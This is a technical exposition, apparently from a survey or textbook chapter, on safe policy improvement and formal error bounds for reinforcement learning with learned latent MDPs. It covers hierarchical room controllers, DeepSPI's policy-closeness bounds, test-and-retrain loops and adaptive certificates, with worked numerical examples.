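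Classical methods for safe policy improvement, which aim to replace a policy without making it noticeably worse, do try to control the error everywhere. As Delgrange and colleagues explain in *Deep SPI*, these methods count the visits to each state-action pair in a finite MDP and use the count to set an error limit for that pair. They then consider every MDP within those limits and accept a new policy only if it is no more than slightly worse than the old one in any of them. One variant keeps the old policy wherever a pair has too few visits, which would have kept the robot out of the shortcut.

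The obstacle is the number of samples needed. CartPole's latent MDP has 1,024 state-action pairs. Estimating one transition probability per pair to within 0.01 would take 18,400 steps for each pair, or about 19 million in total, even if a policy could spread the steps evenly. Even unlimited data from the old policy would not determine the new policy's transition probabilities between merged states, because those probabilities depend on the policy.

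### Choosing among policies that each have a bound

One way around this is to restrict the planner to policies whose losses have already been measured. Delgrange and colleagues do this in their work on rooms, which also supplied the earlier bound for initial states. The planner decides only which exit to take, and the latent policy for that exit chooses the actions inside the room.

The policies come from an algorithm called WAE-DQN. It combines the WAE-MDP with DQN, which trains a network Q to predict the discounted reward of each action. Instead of distilling a finished policy, Delgrange and colleagues train the policy and the abstraction together:

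1. Encode the current state with φ. Usually take the action with the highest Q-value for that code, and occasionally a random one.
2. Store the resulting transition in a replay buffer.
3. Draw transitions from the buffer and update φ and the latent MDP with the WAE-MDP objective, using the current latent policy.
4. Draw more transitions and update φ and Q with the DQN loss.
5. Move a second, slowly changing copy of φ and Q a little towards the new versions. The DQN loss takes its targets from this copy, which keeps the training stable.

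The policy keeps changing during training, so the bound has to come from a separate measurement after training. A program runs the final policy in the simulator and estimates its transition loss and how often it resets.

The planner uses a much smaller MDP. Its states are pairs of neighbouring rooms (the robot's current room and the one it came from), plus a failure state. A 3 × 3 building has only 24 such pairs. The pairs include the previous room because the best exit can depend on where the robot came in. For each exit, the transition probability is the discounted probability that the robot reaches it safely under the corresponding policy.

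Using discounted values as probabilities works because discounts multiply. If the robot always crosses one room in 10 steps and the next in 20, the two values at γ = 0.99 are 0.904 and 0.818. Their product is 0.740, the same as 0.99³⁰. Delgrange and colleagues prove that the small MDP gives the exact discounted value for the whole building if the room values are exact.

### How the bounds combine across rooms

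The room values have errors, and the total error is not simply their sum. During training, the researchers choose the distribution of the robot's starting states in each room. In the building, the planner and the other policies determine where the robot enters. This changes how often it visits each state, and in the worst case the loss measured in training is unrelated to the loss in the building.

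Delgrange and colleagues prove that the two are related if training covers all the states that the robot visits in the building. The transition loss in the building is then at most

L_I + (κ/c) · (average loss of the rooms in training).

L_I is the average error in the learned distribution of entry codes. The number c is the smallest share, over all rooms and exits, of steps that neither leave the room nor reset the episode. If the robot enters each room at the same set of states in training and in the building, κ can be the largest ratio between the training and building probabilities of entering at a state, raised to the power of the number of states. This combined loss replaces L_P in the earlier bound for the initial state.

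The exponent makes the result very sensitive to differences in entry probabilities. If these differ by at most 1% and there are 1,000 states, κ is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. The bound can therefore be small only when the entry distributions match almost perfectly. In the experiments, the training rooms placed the moving obstacles arbitrarily, while in the building their positions depended on earlier events.

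### Predicted and observed success

The test environment is a grid of rooms with 20 × 20 cells each. The robot must reach a distant room while avoiding adversaries, some of which chase it from room to room. It loses a life when it meets an adversary or runs out of time. The rooms have similar structures, so Delgrange and colleagues trained only four policies, one per direction, instead of 36 for nine rooms.

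The four measured transition losses were 0.48, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.78. At γ = 0.99, they give reachability bounds between 48 and 77 for a single room, before combining rooms. As in the WAE-MDP experiments, the method's formal guarantee is uninformative at these losses.

The table compares the planner's predictions with 30 runs in each environment.

| Rooms | Lives | Adversaries | Observed success rate | Predicted discounted value | Observed discounted value |
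| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 × 3 | 1 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| 3 × 3 | 3 | 11 | 0.70 | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| 5 × 5 | 3 | 23 | 0.49 | 0.176 | 0.0078 |
| 5 × 5 | 5 | 23 | 0.57 | 0.346 | 0.0083 |
| 7 × 7 | 7 | 47 | 0.027 | 0.0042 | 0.0000056 |

This worked as a way of finding a controller. DQN trained on the whole nine-room grid never learned to reach the target, even with three lives and extra rewards for getting closer. The four policies also transferred to 25 rooms, but hardly at all to 49.

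The predicted discounted value is too high in all five rows, by a factor of about 2 in the first and about 760 in the last, although Delgrange and colleagues describe the observed values as close to the predicted ones. At least part of the error is in the timing. In the second row, the success rate of 0.70 and discounted value of 0.010 are what would result if every successful run took about 420 steps. The predicted value of 0.434 would require about 83 steps or fewer, even if every run succeeded. The latent MDPs may have predicted whether the robot arrives better than when it arrives, but the table has no undiscounted predictions to test this.

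These numbers come from *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, the earlier version of the work. The published version, *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2025), reports case studies with moving obstacles and visual inputs.

### Limiting how far the policy can move

Another approach allows new policies but keeps each one close to the policy that gathered the data. In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange and colleagues measure closeness by the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. D is the largest such ratio over all states and actions. The new policy must also give positive probability to exactly the same actions as the old one.

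The proof follows the earlier derivation of the value bound, but it averages the new policy's gap Δ over the states that the old policy visits. Switching to the new policy's actions can increase each error by a factor of at most D, and the same is true of the gap one step later. So

Δ ≤ D(L_R + γK_V·L_P) + γDΔ.

If γD is below 1, this gives

Δ ≤ (L_R + γK_V·L_P) / (1/D − γ).

When D = 1, this is the bound for an unchanged policy. The bound grows without limit as D approaches 1/γ. At γ = 0.9, dividing by 1/D − γ multiplies the losses by 10 for D = 1, by 19 for D = 1.05 and by 110 for D = 1.1.

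In the shortcut example, D = 1.05 allows the new policy to take the shortcut with probability 0.00105 instead of 0.001. The bound on the gap at the junction is then about 0.009, and the true gap is about 0.0005. Always taking the shortcut would need D = 1,000, so the theorem does not cover that change.

The policy can still shift toward the shortcut gradually if the program gathers new data after each update. Raising the shortcut's probability from 0.001 to 0.5 takes at least 59 updates at γ = 0.9 and 619 at γ = 0.99. Long before then, the robot would have tried the shortcut often enough to discover the collisions. The limit severely restricts a model checker, though, because the policies it returns are usually deterministic. A deterministic policy gives most actions probability zero, so it is never close, in this sense, to a policy that explores.

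The main theorem concerns improvement. If the latent MDP predicts that the new policy earns more than the old one, the real improvement is at least the predicted one minus

ζ = N(L_R/γ + K_V·L_P) · [1/(1/D − γ) + 1/(1 − γ)],

where N is the old policy's average episode length. There are two fractions because the latent MDP may be wrong about both policies.

This guarantee is useful only when the losses are extremely small. With episodes of 200 steps, γ = 0.99, D = 1.005, K_V = 1 and both losses equal to 0.001, ζ is about 120. That is more than the largest possible difference in value between two policies, which is 100 if rewards lie between −1/2 and 1/2. Reducing ζ to 1 would require losses of about 0.000008. For discrete latent spaces, Delgrange and colleagues also give a version that estimates the losses from samples. By its formula, estimating ζ to within 1 with 95% confidence would take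 about 53 billion steps in this example.

### Keeping the right states apart

A policy change can also make a good embedding function bad. Suppose a process reaches state A with probability 0.9 and state B with probability 0.1, and φ gives both the same code. A cautious action has the same result in both states, while a risky one earns 2 in A and loses 20 in B. As long as the policy nearly always chooses the cautious action, A and B have almost the same value and merging them does little harm. If the first few risky tries all happen in A, the agent may switch to the risky action in both states, which earns −0.2 on average. Separate codes would allow a policy that takes the risk only in A, but the old policy rarely took the risky action, so its data contain little that would train φ to separate the two states.

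Delgrange and colleagues call this a confounding policy update, and they prove a result that limits it. Suppose we draw a state that the old policy visits, and then another from the same cell. For any ε, the new policy's values in the two states differ by at most ε with probability at least

1 − 4(L_R + γK_V·L_P) / (ε(1/D − γ)).

With losses of 0.001, K_V = 1, γ = 0.9 and D = 1.05, at least 85% of such pairs have values within 1 of each other. Unlike the earlier bound for pairs of states, this one also holds in a continuous space, because it doesn't divide by the probability of a single state. The remaining pairs, up to 15%, may involve the states just before a failure.

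DeepSPI, the algorithm based on these results, modifies PPO. PPO removes the incentive to move an action's probability outside a chosen range around its old value, but the probability can still leave that range. DeepSPI subtracts the reward and transition losses from PPO's estimate of how good each action was, so that PPO's limit applies to them too. Adding the losses directly to PPO's objective could still cause problems, because each update to φ also changes what the policy does.

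A small maze tests this on a version of the A and B problem. The agent sees only images and must sort them into at most 256 codes. It enters an upper corridor with probability 0.8 or a lower one with probability 0.2. At the end of either corridor, moving right earns 1. Moving up earns about 5 in the upper corridor and loses about 47 in the lower. PPO's encoder merged the two ends, and its agent always moved right, for a return of 4.8. DeepSPI kept the ends separate and achieved a return of about 8, the value of moving up only in the upper corridor.

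On randomized versions of 57 Atari games, DeepSPI scored higher overall than PPO and PPO with the DeepMDP losses. Its transition loss was lower on average than DeepMDP's. It took almost four times as long to train as plain PPO. These agents learned from real game frames, so the scores don't show whether a policy chosen inside the model works outside it.

A variant called DreamSPI comes closer to answering that question, because its policy learns only from imagined runs. It made progress in several games, but its median score was below those of the other methods. Delgrange and colleagues attribute the lower score partly to using only fresh data, whereas most world-model agents reuse old data. DreamSPI's latent states are discrete, but it has as many as DreamerV2, which is far too many for a model checker.

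### Testing and relearning

Like CASTLE's, the planning loop of Hudák and colleagues puts no limit on the new policy, but runs it in the simulator and retrains the model on the results. In the shortcut example, the policy planned with the first model would send the robot into the shortcut every time. The chance of 20 trips without a collision is one in a million, so retraining would almost certainly correct the error.

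The loop corrects this error because the policy acts on it. If the model wrongly rated the shortcut as dangerous, a policy that minimizes collisions would avoid it and the error would remain. Also running the policy with the highest predicted collision probability would reveal such errors, at least in a simulator, where collisions are harmless. But both policies might avoid a third route whose predicted risk fell between the other two, however dangerous it really was.

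Poor exploration also made Hudák and colleagues' prototype less stable. They plan to direct exploration to where the model is least precise and to add PAC guarantees.

Even without a bound, testing the loop's final policy on new episodes can give solid evidence about it. If the policy completes 300 new episodes without a failure, its failure probability is below about 0.01 with 95% confidence, however bad the model is. The episodes have to be new because a test record used to choose the policy can understate its risk. For example, if a loop tests 25 policies for 50 episodes each, and every policy has a 0.05 probability of failing per episode, there is an 86% chance that at least one policy has a perfect record.

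The test also has to use the final encoder, because retraining can change which states share a code. In Hudák and colleagues' outline, the program trains the model once more after the last test, then returns the new encoder with the old policy. An implementation should keep the encoder it tested or test the new one.

### Certificates that change with the data

Testing one policy gives little information about how the next will behave. Delgrange proposes adaptive certificates that could address this problem. They would be based on the continually updated error estimates from the forklift example, which a verifier would use to decide how far ahead the agent may plan, reject risky policy updates, and request more data where the safety margin is small. Delgrange sees safe policy improvement as a possible basis for these certificates, but notes that its deep-learning versions still lack a practical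 algorithm that uses the world model to act.

Such a certificate is easy to calculate for the junction. After four trips without a collision, the shortcut's collision probability could still be as high as 0.53 at 95% confidence, so the verifier would not certify it. Showing that the shortcut is no worse than the corridor would take 149 consecutive collision-free trips. The original policy would need about 149,000 trips in total to take the shortcut that many times, while a program that deliberately explored the shortcut would need only 149. If the true collision probability were 0.5, that program would probably see a collision on its first or second trip.

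A whole latent MDP is harder to certify. A program that checks its confidence limits after every trip, and stops as soon as they look good, will be wrong more than 5% of the time, so it needs limits that stay valid under repeated checking. Whenever φ changes, the program must also recount old transitions under the new codes, as VaST does. If the 149 trips take place inside a trained world model, whose training data may also lack forklifts, they can show only that the latent MDP agrees with that model.
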